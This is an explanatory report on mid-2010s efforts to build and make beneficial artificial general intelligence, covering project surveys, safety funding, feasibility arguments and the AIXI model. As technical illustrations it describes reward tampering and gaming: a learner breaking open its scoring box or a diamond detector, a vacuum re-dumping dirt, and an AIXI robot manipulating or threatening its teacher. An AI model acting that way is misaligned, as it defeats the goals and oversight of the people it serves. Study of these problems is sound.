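# Whether artificial general intelligence can be built and made beneficial: the efforts of the mid-2010s and what became of them

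## What was being asked in the mid-2010s, and who was working on it

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and carry out the wide range of intellectual tasks that people can. Nobody had built one by the mid-2010s, but many researchers were confident that one could exist, and several dozen projects were trying to make one. There was no agreed design, and people knew that they did not yet know what it would look like. Far fewer people worked on how to make sure that such a machine would do good.

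### The terms

Researchers define AGI by contrast with narrow AI, which is built for one task or domain. A common example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and maybe at multiplication, but at nothing else (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, 2020). Strictly speaking, the distinction is about breadth, so a system could be general without being very capable, though people who talk about AGI usually mean a highly capable system.

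Two more terms describe how capable a machine is. The term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from surveys of experts' forecasts, which each define it a little differently. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, uses the definition that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom gave their survey respondents: a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Neither term implies that the machine thinks as people do. A chess program can beat a grandmaster by searching through enormous numbers of moves, whereas the grandmaster relies on intuition.

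This report uses a few technical terms throughout. A neural network is a program made of many adjustable numerical connections. Its designers train it by feeding it examples and letting an algorithm adjust the connections until the outputs are right. Deep learning does this with networks of many layers. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that the designers set up to rise when the program does well. An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and an agent can use one to choose what to do. It predicts the likely consequences of each available action, scores them, and takes the action with the highest score.

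"AGI" has never had a settled meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang 2007), an online introduction to the field that the computer scientist Pei Wang of Temple University has maintained since that year, distinguishes several meanings of "general". Some mean a machine that can solve every problem people can solve. Others mean one that can solve every problem any computer could solve. A third meaning, used in Wang's own project among others, is a machine that can at least try any problem it can represent. Critics have often attacked a fourth, a machine that can solve all problems, but according to Wang no project ever proposed one. In their introduction to a book on the field's foundations, Wang and Goertzel treat the precise definition as one of the things the field has to find out.

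People still disagree about what AGI means. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (February 2025) describes an "illusion of consensus", in which journalists, companies and researchers repeat claims about AGI as though everyone meant the same thing by it. Wang, who last revised his page in February 2026, regards the claim that AGI has arrived as a personal opinion, because there is no common measure to check it against.

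### How the general goal fell out of favour and came back

The founders of artificial intelligence wanted a thinking machine, but the several ambitious projects that aimed directly at one all failed. Wang says mainstream researchers gradually moved to particular domains and special-purpose methods during the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the problem was difficult. Another reason was that narrow systems could be useful long before anyone understood intelligence as a whole. As a result, AI became a collection of loosely related subfields without a common theory.

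Calls for general-purpose systems reappeared between about 2004 and 2007. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, which they had begun to compile in 2001, and in 2006 around 40 researchers attended a workshop of the same name. These researchers did not agree on what AGI was or how to get it, but they shared the view that intelligence has many faculties (learning, reasoning, perceiving, acting) that should be studied together. Many of them used "AGI" for what "AI" had originally meant, because other people now used "AI" for something else.

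Mainstream AI researchers did not accept this view, so the group set up its own annual conference in 2008, a journal in 2009, and a society. Its members also put much effort into answering doubters. Wang and Goertzel list the objections they met, which were that AGI was impossible, that there was no such thing as general intelligence, that special-purpose systems would always do better, that it was too early to start, that the whole thing was hype, and that it was dangerous. By the end of 2014, Goertzel (2014) could survey a "broad community" in *Artificial General Intelligence*. Some of its designs were built on explicit symbols and rules, some were meant to let intelligence emerge from simpler parts, and some mixed the two.

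In mainstream AI, a run of deep learning successes from 2012 revived hopes of human-level machines. Some of the richest companies in the field began to describe their results as steps towards AGI, a term that had until then been used by a small community on the edge of the field. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, many people have used "AGI" and "language model" (a neural network trained to predict text) as if they meant the same thing, which Wang considers a mistake.

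### Counting the projects

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), published in November 2017, was the first attempt to list every group working on AGI. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, worked entirely from public material. According to the institute's summary, he went through 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the AGI journal, seven years of conference proceedings and two online lists, and ran many web searches. He sorted the projects by institution, country, size, stated goals, military connections, openness with their code and attention to safety.

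He found 45 projects in 30 countries. Most were in companies or universities, and most were based in the United States. The three largest were DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014; the Human Brain Project, an academic consortium run from Lausanne; and OpenAI, then a San Francisco nonprofit that said it aimed to benefit humanity. Most projects were not active on safety. University groups tended to say they wanted to advance knowledge and tended to do no safety work, while a cluster of corporate projects said they wanted to benefit humanity and did some safety work.

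In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated Baum's survey with a wider search, adding the company database Crunchbase, the code-sharing site GitHub and suggestions from readers. They found 72 active projects. They also found that at least 70 projects in 36 countries had been active in 2017, including 25 that Baum had missed, and that 57 of these were still active in 2020. The table gives both lists for 2017 under the 2020 coding rules and counts a few projects under two types of institution.

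| | Baum's original 45 | All 70 known to have been active in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| University | 20 | 21 |
| Private company | 11 | 32 |
| Publicly traded company | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 |
| Dedicated safety work | 13 | 16 |
| Acknowledged safety issues only | 4 | 11 |
| Dismissed safety concerns | 2 | 4 |
| No identifiable position on safety | 26 | 39 |

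Almost all the projects Baum missed were small private companies or individuals' side projects, so the recount changes our view of who was trying more than our view of where the resources were. Projects with about five or fewer full-time staff counted as small, and those with about fifty or more counted as large. The biggest were over a hundred times the size of the smallest. Four projects were large in 2020: the three Baum had named and Blue Brain, another brain simulation project in Lausanne.

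Both counts are lower bounds based on what projects chose to publish. Six of the 70 had no public website in 2017 and could not have appeared in the original census. A group might work on safety without saying so. Stated goals are even weaker evidence. Only one of Baum's 45 projects named profit as a goal, though about 17 belonged at least partly to companies.

The largest gap in the census arose because Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning, unless those groups explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. This was sensible, because deep learning research was by then so abundant that it would have swamped everything else. They judged Google Brain, Google's other big AI laboratory, to be mainly a narrow AI project, and found no AGI work at Amazon or Apple. But the general-purpose systems of the 2020s came out of deep learning, so the census missed some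 of the work that mattered most to AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues did note that some researchers already expected deep learning to extend to AGI.

### The effort to make AGI beneficial

The organisations devoted to the risks of advanced AI were few and had little money. In August 2015 GiveWell listed five. Three of them (the Future of Life Institute in Boston, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence) were too new to have a budget figure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that approached the problem through mathematics and logic, took in $1,237,557 in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, had a budget of about $1 million for 2013, which covered its work on all kinds of threats to humanity, including AI.

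Mainstream computer scientists had paid the subject little attention until a conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute brought together leading AI researchers, economists, lawyers and the small group already worried about superintelligence. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists DeepMind's three founders on the organising committee and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, among the speakers. The organisers admitted no press and allowed nobody to quote a speaker without permission.

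An open letter followed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories made a mild central request for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." On 11 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories. *AI Magazine* counted nearly 7,000 by the time it printed the text that winter, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the leading figures in deep learning. The institute's website now gives a total of 11,251.

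The letter's attached agenda, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published under the same title, gave the details. Much of it concerned the near future, including jobs, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It set out four problems for computer scientists. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means making sure that a system which meets them has no unwanted effects. Security is protection against deliberate manipulation, and control is the ability of people to intervene once the system is running. A robot vacuum cleaner could pass verification and still lack validity. If it is required to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. One could prove that it meets this requirement perfectly, even though the requirement should have been a clean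 floor.

Russell and his co-authors compared research on machines that might one day surpass people at most cognitive tasks to fire insurance. Householders buy insurance without thinking a fire likely, and they argued that a modest research effort was likewise justified if the chance of success in AI was not negligible.

It is hard to know how far the signatories accepted the longer-term worry, because someone who cared only about reliable software and fair labour markets could also sign in good conscience. GiveWell's staff said they could not tell how many signatories thought loss of control over advanced AI was worth researching, so the length of the list is poor evidence that AI researchers in general had come to hold that view.

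Within days of the letter, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, several times the combined annual budgets of MIRI and the Oxford institute. Most of it was for technical work on AI, according to Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme on safe and beneficial* (2015). About 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million. On 1 July, as Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, the Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million and kept $4 million for later. Three projects were on machines that learn what people prefer by watching how they behave. Others dealt with superintelligent systems and human values (at MIRI), AI that explains its decisions, and human control of weapons. One grant of £1 million went jointly to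 Oxford and Cambridge. It would make the Future of Humanity Institute the largest research institute in the world on its subject, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015).

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project that grew out of GiveWell, added $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's grant competition so that good proposals would not go unfunded. Its staff called the competition the first formal request for proposals in the field. They also noted as a flaw that the organisers had told finalists that bids under $100,000 stood a better chance. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, and the low sums may partly explain why few of the winning projects dealt with deep learning. The institute has since gone well beyond asking for research. In September 2025 it published a statement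 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement has 134,015 signatures.

### Three separate questions

The organisers of the Puerto Rico conference gave Sunday morning to whether, when and how human-level AI would come, and left all discussion of machines' goals and ethics until four in the afternoon. Separating the two topics was sensible, and it leaves three questions. The first is whether a machine with general intelligence can be built at all. The second is by what route: a mathematical theory of ideal decisions, a model of the human mind, a simulation of the brain, or the training of neural networks. The third is whether people can make such a machine do good. It was common in 2015 to be sure of the first answer and have no idea about the second. Settling both would still leave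 the third open, because a machine can be very good at reaching goals that nobody should have given it.

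## Why AGI was thought possible before anyone knew how to build it

In the mid-2010s, people gave two main reasons for thinking AGI was possible. Both were based on the human brain, and neither included a method for writing the program.

### The arguments for

The simpler argument is that the brain is a working example of general intelligence. People master things their ancestors never faced, such as algebra or flying a plane. In *Four Background Claims* (2015), Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, took this as evidence that general intelligence is real and not just a collection of separate tricks. The brain is a physical system, so matter arranged in the right way can be generally intelligent, and there is no obvious reason why the arrangement has to be biological.

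To extend this to computers, the argument also needs the premise that a computer can reproduce the behaviour of any physical system. Soares wrote that this is true if certain versions of the Church-Turing thesis hold. In its original form, the thesis is that a simple idealised computer, the Turing machine, can do any calculation that a person could do by following step-by-step instructions. The argument needs a stronger version that also covers whatever physical objects do.

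David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, thought that the laws of physics already showed AGI to be possible. He argued this in *Creative Blocks*, an essay for the magazine Aeon that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in a shorter form. His premise is the universality of computation, which means that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can be programmed to emulate anything the laws of physics require an object to do, in as much detail as anyone likes. A brain obeys the laws of physics, so some program can do what a brain does.

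This is a strong argument, partly because it doesn't depend on knowing how brains work. It does depend on the laws of physics being ones that a computer can simulate, as the known laws seem to be, and it puts no limit on "enough time and memory". It also proves only that a suitable program exists, without showing how to find it. Deutsch wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that a programmer in 2012 had no better idea of how to write an AGI than Alan Turing would have had in 1950.

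Soares and Deutsch also used evolution to argue that the missing design could not be very complicated. Soares pointed out that the genus *Homo* split from its relatives only 2.8 million years ago, which is very little time for natural selection. Deutsch argued that the crucial information must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and thought it plausible that researchers needed only one more idea to succeed. But the small difference between chimpanzees and people only helps someone who can already build a machine as intelligent as a chimpanzee. Soares partly answered this objection by arguing that, because dolphins are clever too, the building blocks of intelligence probably existed in the mouse-sized ancestor they share with us. He doubted that building a machine as intelligent as a mouse would take centuries, but that is a judgement about the pace of AI research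 and can't be derived from biology.

### The arguments against

The most technical objection comes from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. He showed that if a set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof is consistent and rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, one can write down a true statement that it can't prove. The philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that this separates people from machines. He reasoned that a computer that proves theorems is equivalent to some such set, so there is a true statement it can't prove. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the statement is true, so the mathematician is not that computer, or any other. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate.

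The usual reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that the statement is true *if* the rules are consistent, and the computer can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent. If the rules fully describe her own mathematical thinking, she has no way of checking their consistency, and mathematicians do make mistakes. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine that, much like a person, guesses and is sometimes wrong.

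Penrose's physics, if correct, would be a more serious problem for Deutsch's argument, because a process that no computer can simulate would make its premise false. Ordinary quantum computing in the brain wouldn't, because a conventional computer can simulate a quantum one, though much more slowly. Deutsch said that he and most researchers in his field found neither idea plausible as the source of the brain's abilities, but he didn't give their reasons in the essay. The physicist Max Tegmark gave one in 2000, calculating that delicate quantum states in a warm brain would collapse far too fast to affect its thinking. Penrose's collaborator Stuart Hameroff disputed the assumptions behind that calculation.

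If Lucas and Penrose were right, machines would be less capable than people, at least in mathematics, but it has become harder to say where. AI models solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Fortune (2026). In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, and by July AI had also settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. None of these is the kind of statement that Gödel constructed, so they don't refute Lucas. But they do mean that any such limit still leaves machines able to do a good deal of research mathematics.

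Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, attacked AI's methods in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that most of what a skilled person knows is know-how. An experienced driver sees what the situation calls for without consulting rules, drawing on her body and a lifetime of familiarity with the world. Anyone who tries to write this down as rules will need more rules to say when the first ones apply, and so on without end. If correct, this objection would also limit what a machine could do. Much of it held up well, as programs built from explicit rules did struggle outside well-defined domains.

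But a computer doesn't have to contain the rules of a skill. A neural network follows rules only for arithmetic on its connections, and it learns the skill from examples. Dreyfus later accepted that networks escaped his original objection, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do without similar bodies and needs. The success of deep learning, whose systems nobody fully understands, is strong evidence against treating his objection as a limit on all computers. The objection also never applied to Deutsch's argument, because a simulated brain would follow rules about molecules, not driving.

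John Searle's Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is a different kind of objection. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, he looks up which symbols to send back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, and that running a program therefore can't be enough for understanding. His critics usually reply that the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system, including the rules and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the whole book and still understand nothing. The critics then say that his body would house two minds, one of which knows Chinese, and the two sides still disagree.

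The thought experiment assumes that the room answers perfectly, so even if it is sound, it limits only what a machine understands or experiences. A machine could still do everything a person can do. Soares similarly argued that if computers can't have qualia, the felt qualities of experience, this matters for their intelligence only if it also stops them from solving problems.

Searle also warned that people have always compared the mind to the latest technology, first steam engines and then telegraph systems, and that the computer is just another metaphor. Deutsch replied that universality follows from the known laws of physics and is not a metaphor. His reply is good where behaviour is concerned but weaker against Searle's main point, which was that simulating a thing doesn't always produce it. For example, simulating a rainstorm doesn't produce rain, although simulating a proof does produce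 a proof.

### Problems that unlimited computing power would not solve

People knew that they didn't know how to design an AGI, and some of the experts who answered surveys also said that the methods needed were still missing. Soares distinguished two meanings of "we don't know how" in his account of MIRI's approach, which MIRI published that summer. Some problems have a brute-force solution, a program that would work with unlimited computing power, and the difficulty is finding one that runs on a real machine. For others, nobody could write the program even for a computer the size of Jupiter.

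Chess is his example of a problem that moved from one group to the other. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must be a hoax. Poe was right, as there was a man hidden inside. But he reasoned partly that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move dictates the next.

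Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on programming a computer for chess described how a machine could, in principle, play perfectly. From the current position, the machine lists every legal move, then every reply to each, until every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards, assuming that it will always pick the move with the best result for itself and that its opponent will pick the one with the worst. This gives each available move a definite value, and the machine plays the best one. No computer could finish this search, because there are too many possible games. Soares says Deep Blue beat the world champion 46 years later, which fits the single game it won against Kasparov in 1996 better than the match it won in 1997. Deep Blue relied on shortcuts and approximations, but the method it approximated was already understood.

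Soares thought that much of AI had reached Shannon's stage. For example, a brute-force program could learn to answer questions from an indestructible box that shows a picture, asks about it and scores the answers. The program would treat every possible computer program, up to some length, as a guess about how the box works. It would discard the guesses that don't fit what it has seen, give more weight to the simpler ones among those that remain, and choose the answers that they predict will score highest. The same method works for any reinforcement learning problem, and its best-known form is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent.

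The box has to be indestructible because the method uses only the score each guess predicts, not how the guess arrives at it. If the program could break the box open and fix the score at the maximum, that would probably be the highest-scoring plan.

Now give the Jupiter-sized computer an internet connection, some robotic factories and a simple goal, which is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. In Soares's simplified sketch, the machine has to do three things:

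1. Use what it observes to build a model of the world.
2. Predict how the world would change under each plan it could carry out.
3. Look inside those predictions, see which future contains the most diamond, and carry out that plan.

The brute-force method runs into trouble at the first step. It can find programs that correctly predict the machine's sensor readings, but nothing in those programs is labeled "carbon atom", so the machine can't use them to count diamonds. Even if the designers somehow wrote a readable model with atoms and bonds in it, the machine might learn that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and rebuild the model. Its definition of diamond would still have to work after the change, and nobody knew how to ensure that. People seem to manage it by starting with a middle-level model, of things like rocks and other people, and adding deeper levels as they discover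 them, but nobody had turned this into an algorithm. Soares said that the second and third steps had no brute-force solution either.

Attaching a diamond detector and rewarding the machine for high readings would turn the task back into a problem with a score, which brute force can solve, but it would also give the machine a reason to tamper with the detector.

Soares concluded that nobody could yet create an AGI even by brute force. If AGI means a machine that can learn a wide range of tasks, this is too strong by his own account, since brute force can handle any task that has a reliable score. Nobody knew, even in principle, how to make a machine pursue a goal in the world itself. By contrast, the remaining problem with learning from rewards was practical. DeepMind's founders seem to have seen it that way. According to Soares, they counted the completion of co-founder Shane Legg's thesis,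 on the theory of such learning, among four signs that it was time to start work on AGI.

### Philosophy first, or engineering

Deutsch thought that building AGI was a philosophical problem that computer science and brain research would not solve on their own. He believed that people are set apart by their ability to create new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people form explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by extracting them from data. He argued that until researchers understood how a mind does this, they couldn't say what an AGI program should do.

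In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch argued that an AGI has no "fixed, testable criterion" for a successful output, and that programmers would therefore have to give up their usual technique of defining an objective and training a program to meet it. The full version of his 2012 essay gives the example of a program meant to explain dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies. You can't specify that program by listing the acceptable explanations, because you would then have found them yourself.

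You could, however, specify a way of checking explanations without knowing any of them in advance. A program could propose candidates and test them against the astronomical data, and the hard part would be searching efficiently. On this view, the remaining work looks more like engineering. There is also a precedent for producing intelligence without a theory of it, since human minds evolved. Deutsch considered whether people could evolve an AGI in a simulated world. He objected that this would be deeply immoral, because nobody knew how to do it without causing enormous suffering, but he didn't say it was impossible.

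Soares took a position between these two. He agreed that something basic was missing, but he accepted that researchers were making neural networks more capable by trial and error, without a theory of why they worked so well. He worried about relying on the result. He described a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One winning design used its circuit tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The circuit met the target, but it would have been useless in another room. Testing it in a simulation without radio waves would not have revealed the problem.

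Engineering has since gone much further than Deutsch's argument would suggest, but he has not changed his mind. In Sana's podcast conversation *David Deutsch*, he said that language models had perhaps doubled his writing speed. He thought they were going in "a great direction", but one "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI. He said that a brain and a computer running a chess engine or a language model are equivalent as hardware but differ in their programs, and that nobody understands the AGI program even in principle. For him, the sign of progress would be a book or paper that explained what general intelligence is.

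Deutsch's standard is stricter than the ability to do a wide range of tasks. He holds that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Solving problems that people set would not qualify a system, however hard the problems are, and most of the mathematical results of 2026 are solutions to such problems. Noam Brown of OpenAI made a similar distinction when he said that the company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics", as quoted in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

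Deutsch has nevertheless agreed that one achievement would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a public conversation on 24 September 2025 in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future model, GPT-8. In Altman's example, the model worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for about a century, and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. If a model trained in the usual way did this before anyone had written the paper Deutsch is waiting for, it would refute his claim that the philosophy has to come first.

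## The mathematical theory of an ideal agent

AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent meant to learn any task that can be learned, given unlimited computing power. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist then at the Swiss institute IDSIA, introduced it in 2000. He defined ideal behaviour first, hoping to find practical programs that came close to it, while most AI researchers were improving existing programs step by step. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but added that it was more a definition than an algorithm.

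### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle, AIXI acts, and its environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. Rewards can be rare. In chess, for example, the agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. The only assumption about the environment is that some computer program could produce its responses. AIXI uses the brute-force method that Soares described, treating every possible program as a hypothesis and discarding those that don't match what has happened so far. Each program has a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. AIXI uses these weights to average the rewards that the remaining programs predict for each course of action, and takes the action with the highest expected total.

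Ray Solomonoff proposed this weighting in 1964 to predict how any sequence will continue. It is a precise form of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate the principle with an intelligence test that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The obvious answer is 10, because the *k*th number is 2*k*. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next number is 58. Both formulas fit the evidence, and people answer 10 because 2*k* is simpler.

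Suppose there are only three programs, A, B and C, which are 3, 5 and 8 bits long. Their starting weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256. AIXI then observes something that A did not predict, and discards A. B's weight is eight times C's, so after AIXI rescales the two remaining weights to add up to 1, B has 8/9 and C has 1/9.

AIXI now chooses between going left and going right, looking only one step ahead. B predicts a reward of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, while C predicts 0 on the left and 10 on the right. The expected reward is 8/9 × 1, or about 0.89, for going left and 1/9 × 10, or about 1.11, for going right. AIXI therefore goes right, even though it gives B eight times the weight of C. If it gets no reward there, it discards C and goes left from then on.

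The full formula, for an agent in cycle *k* of a life that lasts *m* cycles, is:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right:

- $q$ is a program, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight.
- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing $U$ amounts to choosing a programming language. The condition under the last sum keeps only those programs that, when $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ in question, including those AIXI has already received.
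- $r_k + \cdots + r_m$ is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- Each $\sum$ before the bracket adds up over everything the environment might return in one cycle, and each $\max$ picks the best action for one cycle. They alternate because AIXI will see each response before it has to choose again.
- $\arg\max$ means the action that gives the highest result, and this is the action $a_k$ that AIXI takes.

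This resembles Shannon's method for perfect chess, but it takes a weighted average over possible responses instead of assuming the opponent's strongest reply. The formula also covers environments that involve chance, which Hutter treats as mixtures of deterministic programs.

AIXI's best guarantee is about prediction, and *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) sets out the proof. If the shortest description of a computable environment is *K* bits long, the squared errors in AIXI's predicted probabilities add up to no more than about 0.69*K* on average, over any number of cycles. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that total is at most about 693, so the errors must eventually become very small. But AIXI learns only about the consequences of the actions it takes, which is a serious weakness.

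### A measure of intelligence

Shane Legg, who was Hutter's student before he co-founded DeepMind, worked with him on using the same weighting to define intelligence. They collected definitions from psychologists and took the common core to be an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of an agent *π* is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

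Here *μ* is an environment, and *E* is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there. An agent scores well by collecting reward in many environments, and simpler environments count more. Deep Blue would do badly, since it could not cope with a change in the rules of chess. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximises this same weighted sum.

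Legg and Hutter put no limits on how the agent works inside, so a program that takes a trillion years over each move scores as well as one that answers at once. Yet much of human intelligence lies in coping with limited time and memory. An agent could even score well with no intelligence in the ordinary sense. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, pointed out that if distant rewards count for little, a table of AIXI's choices for enough initial steps would score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

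The measure also does not assess whether the agent's goals are good. All goals enter as rewards, and an agent that collects rewards by harming people gets full credit for them. When Hutter imagined a robot with an AIXI brain living among people, he listed manipulating or threatening its teacher for more reward among the behaviours to investigate before anyone took the risk.

The measure is also hard to apply, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to derive a usable test, one of several from this period. Others object to the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. That objection is hard to dismiss,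 since a preference for simple explanations doesn't show that success in simple environments should count for more.

### A version that runs on a computer

No computer can run AIXI, however fast it is. Running AIXI requires knowing what every program would output, but some programs run forever without producing anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, called this the theory's major drawback. He also designed a limited version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs below a certain length and running time. A computer could run AIXI*tl* in principle, but only by brute force, and the number of programs doubles with every extra bit of length.

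Veness and his colleagues, who included Hutter and David Silver, built the first practical approximation of AIXI, called MC-AIXI-CTW, and published the journal version in 2011. They replaced both of the impossible parts of AIXI with methods that need less computation.

For learning, "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaces the set of all programs with a set of prediction trees. Each tree predicts the next bit of experience from at most the last 32 to 96 bits, depending on the task. A method called context tree weighting averages the predictions of all the trees, giving more weight to simpler ones. The time per prediction doesn't grow as the agent gains experience.

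For planning, they replaced the search through every possible future with Monte Carlo tree search, which had recently made computer Go programs much stronger. The agent simulates a few hundred or a few thousand random futures, using the prediction trees to predict how the environment will respond. It runs more simulations of the actions that have looked promising so far, then takes the one with the highest average reward. In the researchers' Pac-Man task, an action, an observation and a reward together take up 26 bits, so an exact search only four moves deep would have to consider up to 2¹⁰⁴ sequences, or about 2 × 10³¹. The agent used 500 simulations when it was learning.

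The agent was tested on nine tasks, including small mazes, tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable opponent, and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. It started without the rules and learned by trial and error. On the eight smaller tasks it came close to the best possible score, and it matched or beat two rival learning programs. But it learned slowly, needing half a million cycles to master tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random, and five million for Kuhn poker.

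Pac-Man was the hardest. The agent had to find food in a 17-by-17 maze with four ghosts, and it could not see the whole board. In each cycle it received 16 bits, which encoded where the adjoining walls were, whether a ghost or food was visible in each direction, roughly how close any food it could smell was, and whether it was under the effect of a power pill. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which is when Pac-Man can eat them, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

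One design learned nine different tasks, which was unusual in 2011, but it was very far from general ability. The researchers set the memory length, planning depth and amount of random exploration separately for each task. When they replaced the tree search with a much simpler planner, the agent did about as well on most of the smaller tasks, so those tasks had hardly tested its planning. They also said it was unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, because its prediction trees could only pick up patterns in a short stretch of recent bits.

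Hutter was more hopeful. In 2012 he wrote that it would be sensational if one algorithm learned hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, and that a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW could probably do it. By 2015 Veness and Silver had helped DeepMind build an algorithm that learned 49 of them, but it was based on a neural network.

### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so AIXI's weights do too. This matters little for prediction alone, because a compiler of fixed length can translate between any two languages, so changing the language adds only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter showed that the effect of changing the language is not limited in this way for AIXI.

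Leike and Hutter constructed a language in which a very short program describes a world where everything happens normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, such as always turning left. The first time it does anything else, its reward drops to zero permanently, which they call going to hell. The agent could disprove this only by deviating from the policy, and the expected loss is too great for it to try. Experience doesn't correct the agent either, because while it follows the policy, the hell program makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture of programs and so never loses weight.

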